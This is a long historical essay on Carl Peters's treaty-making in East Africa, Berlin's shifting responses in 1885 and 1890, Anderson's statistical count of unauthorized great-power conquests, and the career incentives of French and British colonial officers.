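Peters was 28 when he helped found the Society for German Colonization in March 1884. Other German societies campaigned for colonies, but this one meant to acquire some. By September the foreign ministry had rejected one of his plans and refused to support another, and the society's roughly 350 members, who had paid for an expedition, were growing impatient. In mid-September Peters settled on Usagara, a district inland from Zanzibar. He told the ministry of the plan in a letter on 20 September, without asking permission, and sailed from Trieste with three companions on 1 October.

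His letter mentioned "hints confidentially given us", implying that the government secretly backed him, a claim that might have won him protection in 1884. According to *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885* (1978), which draws on the ministry's files, Peters later explained that the hints came from a conversation on 19 August with a privy councillor named Hahn. Hahn had retired two years earlier, and they spoke almost a month before Peters thought of Usagara. In 1917 Peters told the opposite story, writing that the government had done everything in its power to prevent a colony in East Africa, which gave him all the credit.

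In its reply of 3 October, which Peters found waiting when he reached Zanzibar a month later, the ministry told him that he was travelling at his own risk and could not count on protection for any territory he claimed. Officials had softened the reply while drafting it. The first version cautioned him against annexations anywhere in East Africa, but the version that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck approved mentioned only land claimed by the Sultan of Zanzibar. Paul von Hatzfeldt, the state secretary for foreign affairs, then added "especially" before the reference to the sultan, so that nobody would assume Berlin was bound to endorse claims further inland. The final letter discouraged Peters without banning annexations outright, and Berlin remained free to accept his claims.

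Peters crossed to the mainland on 10 November and reached a French mission at Bagamoyo, on the coast, 37 days later. By then he had made at least ten treaties covering about 140,000 square kilometres, by Anderson's figure. That averages up to 14,000 square kilometres a treaty, though the party travelled on foot and had left much of its food behind to make room for gifts. One of the four Germans died, another nearly did, and porters had to carry Peters in a hammock after he burned his foot.

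### What the chiefs signed

Peters followed much the same routine with each chief. He asked permission to camp and had his men spread rumours of his great power. He then handed out rum and gifts, obtained a signature and raised the German flag. A short speech, a cheer for the Kaiser and three volleys of rifle fire completed the ceremony.

The treaties were in German, and the chiefs signed with a cross, according to the introduction to *Kaiserlicher Schutzbrief für Carl Peters Gesellschaft für deutsche Kolonisation (27. Februar 1885)*, an edition of the charter that the emperor later granted. In *Arne Perras, Carl Peters and German Imperialism 1856-1918*, a review of Perras's biography of Peters, Vincent (2006) writes that the African interpreters could not have understood the clauses, which used European legal terms. The men who signed also lacked full authority over the land. Yet the emperor's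 charter, translated as *Royal Patent of Patronage for Carl Peters's Society for German Colonization*, treated the society as having acquired the territories "with the right of sovereignty".

Historians mostly have to infer what the chiefs thought they were agreeing to. Peters made the treaties between 19 November and 14 December, which left him two or three days for each, including the march. A chief who let a stranger camp, accepted his presents and watched him leave may well have thought he had made a powerful friend, but is much less likely to have thought he had given away his right to govern.

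Some African rulers who signed such papers used them to strengthen their own position. *Stanford historian follows trail of mercenary European adventurers*, a Stanford News interview with the historian Steven Press about private treaty-makers in general, describes leaders who insisted on clauses about land use and taxes. European governments usually ignored those clauses later, arguing that sovereignty overrode them.

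*Europe and Africa* describes the Sultan of Zanzibar's protest to Berlin on 27 April 1885, in which he claimed all four districts as his own. Bismarck took Peters's treaties at face value and answered that Germany was not interfering with any of the sultan's valid rights. In August he sent five warships into Zanzibar harbour, and the sultan gave way.

### Why Bismarck accepted

The society told the foreign ministry about the treaties on 29 December 1884. Heinrich von Kusserow, the official responsible for colonial affairs, waited for a fuller report, and Bismarck received a memorandum on 15 February. Nine days later, on 24 February, Bismarck decided to make the land a protectorate, and Kaiser Wilhelm I signed the charter on 27 February. The ministry had known about the treaties for eight weeks before Bismarck's decision and had not repeated its warning.

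Bismarck had promised in 1881 that Germany would have no colonial policy while he was chancellor. But he had accepted several colonies since April 1884, and the election that October gave him a reason to accept another. The parties aligned with him had campaigned on colonies and gained seats, while the left liberals, who were less keen on empire, had lost some. In January he wrote to a colleague that the colonial problem was "a vital question" for reasons of domestic policy.

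Peters also promised that his society would govern the territory at little cost to the state, and that valuable crops would grow there. The charter accordingly gave the society authority over Africans and Europeans in the territory, including the power to judge them, under government supervision. In return, the society had to remain a German company with German directors.

Britain was the only power likely to object, and it needed German diplomatic support for its occupation of Egypt. The prime minister, William Gladstone, wrote in December 1884 that the Germans "could do extraordinary mischief to us" in Egypt. Bismarck likewise saw that he could use Egypt to overcome British objections to his colonies. The British were also trying to rescue General Gordon's force at Khartoum and facing a crisis with Russia over the Afghan border.

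Anderson adds that Britain had told Bismarck its interests lay mainly in the island of Zanzibar, not on the mainland. This was at best half true. *The Scramble for East Africa*, an article on British motives, says that the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, had been looking since October for a way to secure the country around Kilimanjaro. One of his officials thought it was "now or never". But in May 1885 the Liberal government assured Berlin that it did not intend to oppose German colonization near Zanzibar. Bismarck ran little risk because Britain needed to avoid offending him, even though its officials wanted part of the mainland themselves.

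Peters's success soon changed what Berlin asked of him. In July 1885 Bismarck told him that the company should take whatever it felt confident of taking, and added, "We shall see later what we can back officially." On 8 February, nearly three weeks before the charter, Peters had already ordered his subordinates to claim more land. He went on to lead the German East Africa Company, which ran the protectorate.

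### A line across East Africa

By the time Peters set out again, Germany and Britain had agreed to divide the mainland. In 1886 they drew a line from the coast to Lake Victoria that put the caravan route from Mombasa on the British side and the one from Pangani on the German side. They set no western limit beyond the lake. In July 1887 Lord Salisbury, now prime minister, promised to discourage British annexations behind the German sphere, on the understanding that Berlin would do the same behind the British one, in territory that included Uganda.

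In 1886 Peters visited Sir William Mackinnon, the Scottish shipowner behind the British company in East Africa, and asked whether he would be satisfied with the provinces between Kilimanjaro and the river Tana. According to *The Scramble for East Africa*, their talks formed the basis of the agreement between the British and German governments. Three years later Peters was claiming land for Germany in the area he had offered to Mackinnon.

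### In search of Emin Pasha

Emin Pasha, originally Eduard Schnitzer, was a German-born doctor who governed Egypt's southernmost province. A Muslim revivalist army, the Mahdists, cut him off in the 1880s, and a British expedition left to rescue him in 1887. A German committee formed in June 1888 to send a second expedition under Peters, who admitted privately that it was "no pleasure trip, but a large-scale colonial, political enterprise". Peters wanted Uganda, southern Sudan and the upper Nile.

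Bismarck refused the committee money in July 1888. But the expedition had supporters in all the main parties, and the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, sent it his warmest sympathies. On 15 August Bismarck wrote that the expedition was "alien to our colonial interests" but had a "high-minded purpose", and wished it success. The committee understandably took this as approval.

Within a month Bismarck had changed his mind. People on the coast of German East Africa rose against the company in September, and he blamed Peters for it. On 14 September he advised the Kaiser against "such an eccentric extension" of German territory. The next day he told the company that he would take no further interest in the expedition unless it got rid of Peters. He planted hostile stories in the newspapers and lobbied the committee's members one by one, but he did not forbid the expedition.

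When Peters reached Zanzibar on 31 March 1889, the Zanzibari authorities would not let his Somali soldiers land, and the sultan had barred the 600 porters Peters meant to hire from joining him. Britain and Germany were blockading the coast because of the revolt. A few days earlier Bismarck had told Salisbury that the blockade should apply to every armed vessel, so the Royal Navy confiscated Peters's weapons. Peters telegraphed his committee three times for help. It answered on 13 May that the "Foreign Office refuses all mediation and support."

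Peters replied that if the government had not wanted the expedition, it should have forbidden it from the start. He had a point, since Berlin had let him raise money in public and sail, and then relied on the British navy and the sultan to stop him.

Peters had planned for more than 700 men but landed on the Kenyan coast in June 1889 with little over a hundred, having slipped past the blockade. The expedition had no trade goods to buy passage or food. As with Voulet's column ten years later, poor supplies must have encouraged the violence that followed. Peters flogged and shot porters and chained the rest to stop them escaping. His men burned villages along the Tana and beyond, raided thousands of cattle and took dozens of captives. Between raids he signed treaties of protection, the first on 12 September, but these are little evidence that anyone consented to German rule.

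Emin had left with the British expedition in April, before Peters landed. Peters heard this on the way and pressed on to Buganda, whose king, Mwanga, was fighting for his throne. Mwanga had turned down British protection while he was winning. In November his enemies drove him out again, and on 1 December he wrote to the British company's agent, Frederick Jackson, to accept it after all. By the time Peters arrived, Mwanga had recovered his capital, and he refused to make Buganda a German protectorate. The treaty he signed on 28 February 1890 promised only friendship and cooperation. Many historians have mistaken it for a treaty of protection, but Mwanga evidently knew the difference and chose between the two according to how badly he needed help.

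### The treaty of 1890

Bismarck had promised these lands away before Peters began his march inland. In December 1888 he assured Salisbury that Peters would get no official support. The following June his ambassador told Salisbury that Uganda and the other territory north and east of Lake Victoria lay outside the sphere of German colonization. In August 1889 Bismarck said in a German newspaper that English friendship was worth far more than anything the expedition could achieve.

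Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in March 1890, while Peters was still in the interior. Wilhelm wanted a larger empire and had wished the expedition well, but his government kept to Bismarck's policy. Early in May the foreign minister, Adolf Marschall von Bieberstein, assured the British that Berlin would treat anything Peters had done as "null and void". News of Peters's treaty with Mwanga reached Europe only later that month, and it made the German government more eager to settle with Britain.

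Britain and Germany signed the Heligoland-Zanzibar Treaty on 1 July. Germany recognized Uganda as part of the British sphere, accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar and gave up Wituland, its small protectorate at the mouth of the Tana. It received Heligoland, a North Sea island group of less than two square kilometres, and some minor concessions in West Africa. Peters came out of the interior at Bagamoyo on 16 July with between eight and ten treaties of protection, and learned that they were worthless. He cabled Berlin but could not get the decision reversed.

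The government still had to manage Peters. The new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, telegraphed that the Kaiser would reward him if he behaved himself, and a few weeks later Wilhelm gave him a medal. Nationalists who felt betrayed by the treaty founded the Pan-German League and, by Vincent's account, tried to make Peters its leader. An adventurer in Germany could see that a conquest might bring him honours even if the government rejected it.

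### How much two cases can prove

| | 1884–85 | 1889–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Britain about the land | None | The line of 1886 and the promise of 1887 |
| Relations with Britain | Britain needed German help over Egypt | Germany needed Britain against France and Russia |
| German rule in East Africa | Untried, and said to be cheap | A company bail-out in 1887 and a revolt in 1888 |
| When Berlin decided | After a report on the treaties | Before news of most of them |
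| Kaiser at the time | Wilhelm I | Wilhelm II |
| Answer | Accepted | Refused |

The change of leaders weakens Anderson's argument less than it might seem to. If personal taste for empire had decided Berlin's answers, Bismarck should have refused Peters in 1885 and Wilhelm II should have accepted in 1890. Bismarck also gave both answers himself, since he accepted Peters's claims in 1885 and had ruled out any in Uganda by June 1889. His decision on Uganda also makes Wilhelm's restraint weaker evidence than Anderson suggests, because to accept Peters's claims in 1890, Wilhelm's ministers would have had to break promises Bismarck had already made.

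Public opinion doesn't explain Berlin's opposite answers well either. Peters was far more famous in 1889 than in 1884, and the seizure of his weapons set off a press campaign against Britain. Pressure to support him was probably at least as strong as before, but Berlin resisted it.

The record of German rule is a more serious rival explanation. In 1885 Bismarck could believe that a company would govern East Africa at its own expense. By 1889 the government had bailed out that company and was paying for a war against rebels provoked by the company's methods. Bismarck might have refused more land from Peters for that reason alone. In September 1888 he wrote to the Kaiser that the expedition would antagonize the British and that he saw no advantage in the territory. This memorandum is better evidence of his reasons than the newspaper article of August 1889, which he meant the British to read.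 To separate the two motives, one would need a case in which Germany had found colonial rule expensive but had nothing to fear from Britain, or the reverse.

The timing also matters for the theory. In 1890 ministers disowned Peters before they knew exactly what he had acquired, so the pressure to keep a completed conquest had little time to build. Bismarck had also made a refusal believable through a promise to Salisbury, since breaking it would have lost Germany the British goodwill it needed.

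Historians disagree about how dangerous it would have been to keep the land. Anderson emphasizes the Nile, which rises in Lake Victoria and supplies Egypt with water. He argues that Britain had come to see the whole valley as vital, and that Berlin knew it. *The Scramble for East Africa* disputes this. Early in 1890 Salisbury refused to appoint a consul in Uganda, and he at first saw no objection to a deal that gave away the western Nile basin. The land behind the coastal spheres came eleventh of thirteen points for the negotiations, and Britain secured Uganda early in the talks because Germany did not contest it.

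Salisbury instructed his negotiator that Britain ought to hold the whole Nile watershed, so the article probably goes too far in treating the river as little more than a point on the map. But its account of Uganda changes the comparison. If the promise of 1887 had largely settled who would have Uganda, Berlin was honouring a bargain as well as avoiding a fight. Breaking that bargain would still have been dangerous, since Bismarck thought he needed Britain to keep the peace in Europe and had offered Salisbury an alliance in January 1889. The two cases support the claim that relations with Britain mattered a great deal, but they cannot show whether the danger came from the Nile, the earlier agreements or Germany's position in Europe.

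### Whose agent was Peters?

Anderson treats the 1884 march as a private venture but the 1889 expedition as a principal-agent problem, because Bismarck and Peters wanted different things and the Kenyan coast had no telegraph until 1890. This distinction is not convincing. The committee that sent Peters in 1889 was as private as the society behind the 1884 march, and Peters spent two months in Zanzibar, which had a telegraph, while Berlin made its views plain. He lacked official support but could go on without it.

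Perras's biography, as Vincent summarizes it, also puts the initiative with Peters. It argues that colonial enthusiasm had deep roots in German society and that Bismarck saw Peters's treaties as a chance to please people he depended on. Perras rejects an older view that Bismarck imposed colonies from above to distract Germans from economic crisis and socialism. The files support the view that Peters took the initiative in 1884. *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885* finds no evidence for the historian F. F. Müller's claim that the ministry had secretly discussed a protectorate with Peters before he left, even in the documents Müller cited.

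In *Rogue Empires*, Press puts men like Peters even further from the state. Between 1882 and 1885, he writes, adventurers and firms produced hundreds of deeds by which they claimed to buy political rights from African rulers, often in competition with European governments. By his count, nearly 31 per cent of Africa's land was under the control of such companies and individuals at some point. On this view, a government that accepted a claim was more like a buyer taking over someone else's doubtful title than an employer forgiving a disobedient servant. That describes February 1885 well, since the charter confirmed rights that the society said it already held, but it fits the following years less well, when the company governed under Berlin's supervision and with Berlin's money.

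Peters became a state official only in 1891, when the government made him imperial commissioner in the Kilimanjaro region. Vincent writes that Paul Kayser, the head of the colonial office, hoped to use him and the Pan-Germans by bringing him into official policy. He was no easier to control as a salaried official. His brutality helped provoke another uprising, and he had to leave his post years before his formal dismissal in 1897.

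## Counting unauthorized conquests, 1816 to 2014

Too much else changed between 1885 and 1890 for Peters's two expeditions to show why Berlin kept one set of claims and refused the other. With enough cases, a researcher can compare conquests that were alike in most respects. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson lists 258 acquisitions of territory by great powers between 1816 and 2014, in what he describes as the first comprehensive count. He could establish who had made the decision in 251 of them. In 55 of those, or 22 per cent, no leader in the capital had approved the acquisition beforehand.

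Anderson calls this "nearly one-in-four", though it is slightly closer to one in five. The seven acquisitions he could not classify hardly affect the figure. The share would be 21 per cent if leaders in the capital had approved all seven, and 24 per cent if they had approved none.

### What the count includes

Anderson counts an acquisition only if it was coercive, it succeeded, and the new owner intended to keep the land. The land also had to be foreign and either inhabited or claimed by someone else. These criteria exclude Alaska, which the United States bought, and the occupation of the Saar after the First World War, which Britain and France meant to be temporary.

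He counts nine powers, each only for the years when it ranked as a great power: Britain, France, Germany (at first Prussia), Austria-Hungary, Italy, Russia, the United States, Japan and China. Portugal and King Leopold II of the Belgians took large parts of Africa, but neither is in the data.

Anderson classed an acquisition as intentional if the head of government or the minister for foreign affairs, defence or the colonies had ordered or approved it in advance. In wartime, approval from the military high command was enough. Before calling an acquisition unauthorized, he wanted a primary source, or at least two secondary sources, indicating that none of these people had approved it. According to the notes to *Inadvertent Expansion*, he met this standard in all but three of the 55 cases.

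This was often difficult to find out, because historians tend to explain why a power wanted a territory or how it governed it afterwards, and many write, without naming anyone, that "Russia" or "the British Empire" took it. But Anderson published his data with a codebook that gives his reasons and sources for each case, so others can check his decisions.

The 22 per cent is a share of entries in a list, and is a poor measure of how much land or how many people governments acquired in this way. Tahiti counts as one entry, as does Manchuria, which had tens of millions of inhabitants. The division into entries is also partly a matter of judgement. The conquest of French Sudan, which took Borgnis-Desbordes, Archinard and their colleagues more than a decade, appears as two entries, while Japan's capture of Germany's Pacific islands in October 1914 appears as three. About 80 per cent of Anderson's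 entries match ones in the Correlates of War project's older list of territorial changes, and he thinks some mismatches arise because the two lists divide events differently.

### The African cases

By a count from Anderson's list, Britain made 20 of the 55 unauthorized acquisitions, France 19, Russia seven, Germany and Japan four each, and the United States one. Twenty-four of the 55 were in sub-Saharan Africa, more than in any other region. Of these, nine date from before 1880, twelve from the Scramble, and three from the First World War.

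| Power | Unauthorized acquisitions in sub-Saharan Africa, 1880–1904 |
|---|---|
| France | Gabon (June 1880), Congo (September 1880), southern French Sudan (February 1883), northern French Sudan (April 1893), Ubangi-Shari, now the Central African Republic (August 1894), Chad (April 1900) |
| Germany | South-West Africa (April 1884), Togoland (July 1884), East Africa (May 1885), Wituland (May 1885) |
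| Britain | Rhodesia (September 1890), Nigeria (March 1900) |

The list also includes France's acquisition of eastern Morocco in June 1904, but that was in North Africa. Some of the twelve codings are open to dispute, including that of Rhodesia, where London let its High Commissioner decide.

The twelve cases are not enough to calculate what share of acquisitions in the Scramble were unauthorized, because the chapter names only the unauthorized ones. That calculation would also require the number of African territories that governments ordered their officers to take in the same years.

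### Telegraphs and risk

Anderson's theory implies that unauthorized acquisitions should be rarer where the capital had more control and where the geopolitical risk was higher. He measures control by whether the territory had a telegraph station linked to the world network when the power acquired it. He counts an acquisition as risky if the territory belonged to, bordered or was allied with another great power, if taking it broke an agreement with one, or if it belonged to a strong regional state such as Mexico or the Ottoman Empire.

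| | Unauthorized share if yes | Unauthorized share if no | Gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% | 38% | 30 points | 23 points |
| High geopolitical risk | 9% | 32% | 23 points | 14 points |

Anderson's totals imply that 131 of the territories had a telegraph station and 120 did not. Agents acted without approval in ten of the territories with a station and 45 of those without one. Slow communication gave agents an opportunity to act without approval, but the capital had still approved 75 of the 120 acquisitions where there was no telegraph.

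The simple gaps could be misleading. Telegraphs spread over time and reached nearby places first, so a territory without one was also likely to be an early or a distant acquisition. Anderson tried to separate these influences with a linear probability model. It scores each acquisition 1 if it was unauthorized and 0 if it was not, and then fits an equation of this form:

chance of being unauthorized = *a* + *b* × telegraph + *c* × risk + *d* × year + …

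Here "telegraph" and "risk" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the telegraph were the only factor in the equation, *a* would be 38 per cent and *b* would be minus 30 points, the raw gap. With the other factors included, *b* is the gap that remains between otherwise similar acquisitions. Besides the year, Anderson included the distance from the capital, whether the acquisition was part of a wider war, and whether the power used mainly force or diplomacy. He also included the power's relative strength, whether it was a democracy, and how well its institutions gathered information.

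The remaining gaps are 23 percentage points for the telegraph and 14 for risk, although the book calls them percentages. A 38 per cent chance that falls by 23 points becomes 15 per cent, whereas a fall of 23 per cent would leave it at 29 per cent.

Both estimates are rough, with standard errors that give a 95 per cent range of about 9 to 38 points for the telegraph and 3 to 25 for risk. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because some entries describe the same event and the standard errors, as Anderson describes them for this regression, do not allow for this. Britain and France, for example, each have an entry for the capture of German Togoland in August 1914.

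A straight-line equation can also predict probabilities below zero or above 100 per cent, so Anderson repeated the analysis with logistic regression, which cannot. The results held, and they held again when he used other measures of democracy and when he allowed for each great power in turn. None of the other factors was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so he found no good evidence that democracies or weaker powers were more prone to unauthorized expansion.

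### What the telegraph measure misses

The telegraph result is the stronger of the two, but its meaning for Africa is unclear. Judging by the exceptions listed in the notes to *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson coded all twelve Scramble cases as having no telegraph. But this coding is a poor guide to whether the agent could have asked his government first. Peters marched inland in 1884 from Zanzibar, which had a telegraph. The line reached Bamako in April 1883, two months after Anderson's date for southern French Sudan, so the nearest station was probably not far behind the troops. Nigeria is also coded as having no telegraph in 1900, although the cable had reached Lagos, Brass and Bonny in 1886, which makes sense only if the entry refers to the interior.

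A telegraph can also change how an acquisition is classed without changing the acquisition itself. Lugard's campaign against Kano would count as authorized under Anderson's rule, because the telegraph let ministers question him and consent before his troops marched. Without it, Lugard might well have fought the same war, which would have counted as unauthorized.

Timing also complicates the comparison, because 14 of the 45 unauthorized acquisitions in territories without a telegraph took place before 1850, when no overseas territory could have had one. Including the year in the equation helps only if unauthorized expansion would otherwise have risen or fallen steadily over the whole period. A fairer test would compare only acquisitions made after about 1870, when some territories had a telegraph and others did not, though this would leave fewer cases.

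Places with telegraphs probably differed in other ways too. A territory with a station was more likely to have an organized state or to be another power's colony, and an officer could seldom conquer either with a few hundred men. Apart from the regional states included under risk, the equation has no measure of the defenders' strength. Some of the telegraph's apparent effect may therefore be due to governments having to plan the harder conquests themselves.

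The ten unauthorized acquisitions made where a telegraph was available include Manchuria, where the problem was that the army did not obey the cabinet. Six of the other nine were captures of German colonies during the First World War. All six are also coded as high-risk, and Anderson suggests that the confusion of war helped make them possible. The risk was arguably lower than the coding implies, because the countries that took the colonies were already at war with Germany and had little more to fear from it.

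### Risk in Africa

The result for risk depends heavily on Africa. Anderson reran the regression several times, each time allowing one region to have its own baseline level of unauthorized expansion. When he did this for sub-Saharan Africa, the effect of risk was no longer statistically significant. Of the 24 unauthorized acquisitions there, 21 were low-risk, including all twelve from the Scramble. Some of the apparent effect of risk may therefore be due to something else about Africa that made unauthorized conquest common. Risk may still have had an effect, but this result supports the theory much less strongly than the telegraph finding does.

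Anderson's definition of risk also fits the Scramble badly. As he words it, a race between two powers for land that neither held would count as risky only if it broke an agreement. But in Borgu in 1898, British and French troops occupied neighbouring posts in such a race, and Lugard, who commanded the British force, thought the policy dangerous.

### Conquests that governments refused

The most serious limitation is that the data contain only territory that governments kept. They therefore omit Peters's claims of 1890, which Berlin disowned, and the Jameson Raid, which failed. Anderson left out such cases because they are hard to find. When a government ignored an agent's claim or quietly rejected it, history books often omit the episode.

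This makes the risk result difficult to interpret even outside Africa. In a hypothetical data set with three unauthorized conquests made at high risk, the danger could have deterred officers, who attempted only three and had them all accepted, or ministers, who refused twenty-seven of thirty attempts. The data would be the same in either case. Anderson's theory is mainly about ministers, since he argues that risk affects the decision to keep a territory more than the decision to seize it.

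For the same reason, the 55 cases cannot support the common claim that governments usually kept what their agents had seized. The count would be 55 whether governments had refused five other conquests or five hundred. *Inadvertent Expansion* examines five refusals in detail, among them Peters's second expedition, the Ili region and Texas, which President Andrew Jackson declined to annex in 1836–37 for fear of war with Mexico. But Anderson chose them to compare with acceptances, so they cannot be used to estimate how often governments refused.

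He suspects that the share of unauthorized acquisitions is higher than 22 per cent, because leaders who had lost control of their agents had reason to hide it and sometimes destroyed the records. He also thinks that unauthorized attempts plausibly failed more often than planned ones and that capitals rejected more of them, in which case they made up a larger share of attempts than of successes. Both arguments are reasonable, but a minister's private approval could also be missing from the records, which would make the 22 per cent figure too high.

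### Other counts

No one seems to have published an independent recoding of the 258 cases. The closest work to Anderson's is the political scientist Paul MacDonald's 2020 study of "autonomous expansion," which uses examples from British India and sub-Saharan Africa to show how long chains of delegation let empires grow without direction from the capital. Anderson says that his theory builds on this study and extends it beyond formal colonial empires, and he reports no competing count from it. MacDonald endorsed Anderson's book, praising it for correcting the usual view that statesmen plan most border changes.

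Only four of Anderson's 258 acquisitions came after 1945, and the last unauthorized one was Manchuria in 1932. The closest thing to a second count is a dataset by the political scientists Dan Altman and Melissa Lee, which covers attempted conquests since 1950, including failures, by states of any size. Anderson reports that, by their figures, about one in five attempts may have involved soldiers acting without orders from their civilian superiors. In April 1983, for example, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari seized islands in Lake Chad from Chad, against the orders of Nigeria's president.

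The similarity between one in five and 22 per cent does not confirm either figure, because they measure different things. Altman and Lee's figure is a share of attempts, mostly over small pieces of land, while Anderson's is a share of the territory that great powers took and kept. Altman and Lee's data do show that soldiers went on seizing land without orders long after governments could reach them within minutes. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (2022), Altman and Lee argue that the value of the land seldom explains such seizures, and that soldiers' career incentives often do.

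## Promotion and glory in the officers' careers

In 1882 Borgnis-Desbordes received a reprimand for crossing the Niger and attacking Samori's army. He became a colonel the following year, after the occupation of Bamako, which ministers had ordered. The promotion is good evidence that disobedience had not held him back, but much weaker evidence that it had helped him. His record therefore seems to give only limited support to Altman and Lee's view that career incentives explain many unauthorized seizures.

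### Seniority, selection and citations

France promoted its army officers under a law of 14 April 1832. The Ministère de la guerre's *Ordonnance du roi, du 16 mars 1838, pour l'exécution de la loi* set out the detailed rules. Some vacancies went by seniority, to whoever had served longest in the rank below, and the rest went by selection, to officers on a promotion list. In the spring of 1881, senators examining a new promotion bill discussed whether to cut the share filled by selection, according to the list of sittings in the Sénat's *Commission chargée de l'examen du projet de loi sur l'avancement dans l'armée*.

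That May the senators also asked Admiral Cloué, the navy minister who had ordered Borgnis-Desbordes back to Kita earlier in the year, whether the bill should cover the marine infantry and marine artillery. These troops fought on land and supplied many of the officers in the Sudan, but they belonged to the navy ministry. The navy had its own promotion law, the Ministère de la Marine et des Colonies' *Loi sur l'avancement dans l'armée navale* of 20 April 1832, so it is not certain how closely the army's rules applied to marine officers in the early 1880s.

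Belgium's army rules show how a feat of arms could speed up an officer's career. Belgium, like France, promoted some officers by seniority and others by selection, and in Belgium the king made the selection, according to a memorandum to the Chambre des représentants, the lower house of the Belgian parliament. The rules, also in the Chambre's papers, required at least two years as a lieutenant, four as a captain, three as a major, two as a lieutenant-colonel and three as a colonel, so a new lieutenant needed at least 14 years to become a general. In wartime the army could halve each period, reducing the total to seven years. It could waive the minimums entirely for an officer cited in army orders for a proven feat. The French minimums may have been different, but a citation probably helped a French officer too.

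France fought no war in Europe between 1871 and 1914, so an officer in a French garrison had little chance of a citation, but a marine officer in the Sudan could go on campaign every dry season. He or his commander also wrote the report that a citation would depend on. D'Andurain and Krause (2017), in *Pirates, slavers, brigands and gangs*, find that French officers often chose their words to improve or protect their reputations, and could make an uprising sound larger or smaller than it was. Officers believed, for example, that Ahmadu could field 10,000 warriors against Archinard in December 1890, which the two historians think unlikely.

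Politicians at the time evidently took it for granted that colonial service helped a career. In June 1891 the deputy and general Trigoche, in *Proposition de loi portant organisation des troupes coloniales*, proposed merging the marine troops fully into the army. Opponents feared that a merger would favour some officers at the expense of their comrades. Trigoche answered that the annual inspections could ensure a fair choice of men for the colonies, and that every officer should be able to share in the experience and "récompenses" (rewards) of serving there. One reward was a pension, which marine officers could draw after 25 years' service if they had spent six of them overseas, whether or not they had fought.

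The marine infantry also took a larger share of graduates from Saint-Cyr, the academy for infantry and cavalry officers, in 1882 and 1890 than in 1875. Only 12 of the 281 Frenchmen who graduated in 1875 (4 per cent) joined it, according to La Saint-Cyrienne's class history, *58e promotion de l'archiduc Albert*. Its histories of later classes give 40 out of 272 (15 per cent) in 1882 (*65e promotion des Kroumirs*) and 45 out of 432 (10 per cent) in 1890 (*73e promotion du Grand Triomphe*). The increase may reflect the navy's need for officers as much as the cadets' ambition. The figures also leave out gunners such as Borgnis-Desbordes, who had trained at the École polytechnique.

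### British honours and company land

British officers had similar reasons to look for a campaign. A review of a book on the late Victorian army, *Ian F W Beckett, A British Profession of Arms*, describes officers who valued duty and service but also wanted money, honours and advancement, much as clergymen, lawyers and doctors did. Their superiors wrote a confidential report on each of them every year. *The Annual Confidential Report and Promotion in the Late Victorian Army* (Beckett, 2014) argues that flaws in this system made it harder for the army's leading generals to promote the best men. If the reports were a poor guide to merit, success in a campaign probably counted for more, because everyone could see it.

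Chartered companies lacked an army's system of ranks and honours, so they offered property. Jameson's volunteers of 1893 fought for farms, gold claims and a share of the cattle. This gave them a more direct interest in conquest than a French officer had. A captain promoted in the Sudan kept his rank even if France later gave up the territory, but a volunteer could have his farm only if the company took and held the land.

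### Twelve careers

The table shows the careers of twelve men from the case histories, most of whom exceeded their instructions. Gallieni is included for comparison because, as commander from 1886 to 1888, he relied more on treaties than on conquest. Joalland and Meynier completed a mission that Paris had ordered.

| Name | Rank or post before | Act | Immediate response | Ten years later, or as dated |
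|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgnis-Desbordes | Lieutenant-colonel | Destroyed Goubanko and attacked Samori, 1881–82 | An order to withdraw, then a reprimand | General |
| Gallieni | Lieutenant-colonel | Made treaties with Samori and Ahmadu, 1886–87 | None | General and governor of Madagascar |
| Archinard | Colonel | Advanced into Macina, 1893 | Recall | General |
| Boiteux | Naval lieutenant | Entered Timbuktu without permission, 1893 | Thirty days' confinement | Killed himself in 1897 |
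| Bonnier | Lieutenant-colonel | Went on to Timbuktu against the governor's order, 1894 | Dismissal from his command | Killed ten days after his dismissal |
| Joffre | Major | Kept his command after the governor dismissed him, 1894 | Promotion | General |
| Voulet | Captain | Refused to give up his command and had Klobb shot, 1899 | None, as he died within days | Killed by his own soldiers |
| Joalland | Lieutenant | Took over Voulet's mission, 1899 | Promotion to captain | Brigadier general in 1929 |
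| Meynier | Lieutenant | Served as Joalland's second, 1899 | No court martial | Commander at Ouargla, Algeria, in 1913 |
| Lugard | High Commissioner | Prepared the attack on Kano without telling London, 1902–03 | Praise in the Commons | Governor of Northern and Southern Nigeria |
| Jameson | Company administrator | Invaded the Transvaal, 1895–96 | Prison | Prime minister of the Cape |
| Peters | Founder of a colonial company | Claimed land around Uganda, 1889–90 | Berlin disowned his claims but gave him a medal | Out of state service since 1897 |

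Six of the nine Frenchmen became generals, and the other three died within four years of exceeding their orders. None of the nine was dismissed from the army and then lived in obscurity, though this may only be because historians have had little reason to write about such men.

The responses also varied with who was judging. Grodet, the civilian governor, dismissed both Bonnier and Joffre, but promotion by selection depended on their military superiors and the ministry. Bonnier's old chief, Borgnis-Desbordes, had gone on to handle the region's affairs in Paris. An ambitious officer might reasonably have cared more about the opinion of a man like him than about Grodet's.

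### What the officers said

Officers could hardly write in a report that they had attacked a town to win promotion, so their silence about it proves little. They most readily cited danger. Bonnier told Grodet that he had to rescue Boiteux, and Lugard told London that hesitation would endanger the loyalty of other rulers. When Gallieni crossed Futa Toro, on the Senegal river, in 1879, he called the local leader Abdul Bokar Kan an incorrigible troublemaker. He thought Abdul Bokar deserved exemplary punishment so that the colony would have peace and its traders security, according to Kane (1993) in *Le discours des officiers soudanais sur les peuples du Soudan occidental*.

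Gallieni had some grounds for this, because Abdul Bokar was preventing the French from completing the telegraph between Saldé and Bakel. But the hostility Gallieni wanted to punish was partly a response to French plans. Abdul Bokar warned Ahmadu by letter that Gallieni had orders to sketch the empire's fortresses and map roads for a later military column, and French troops did invade.

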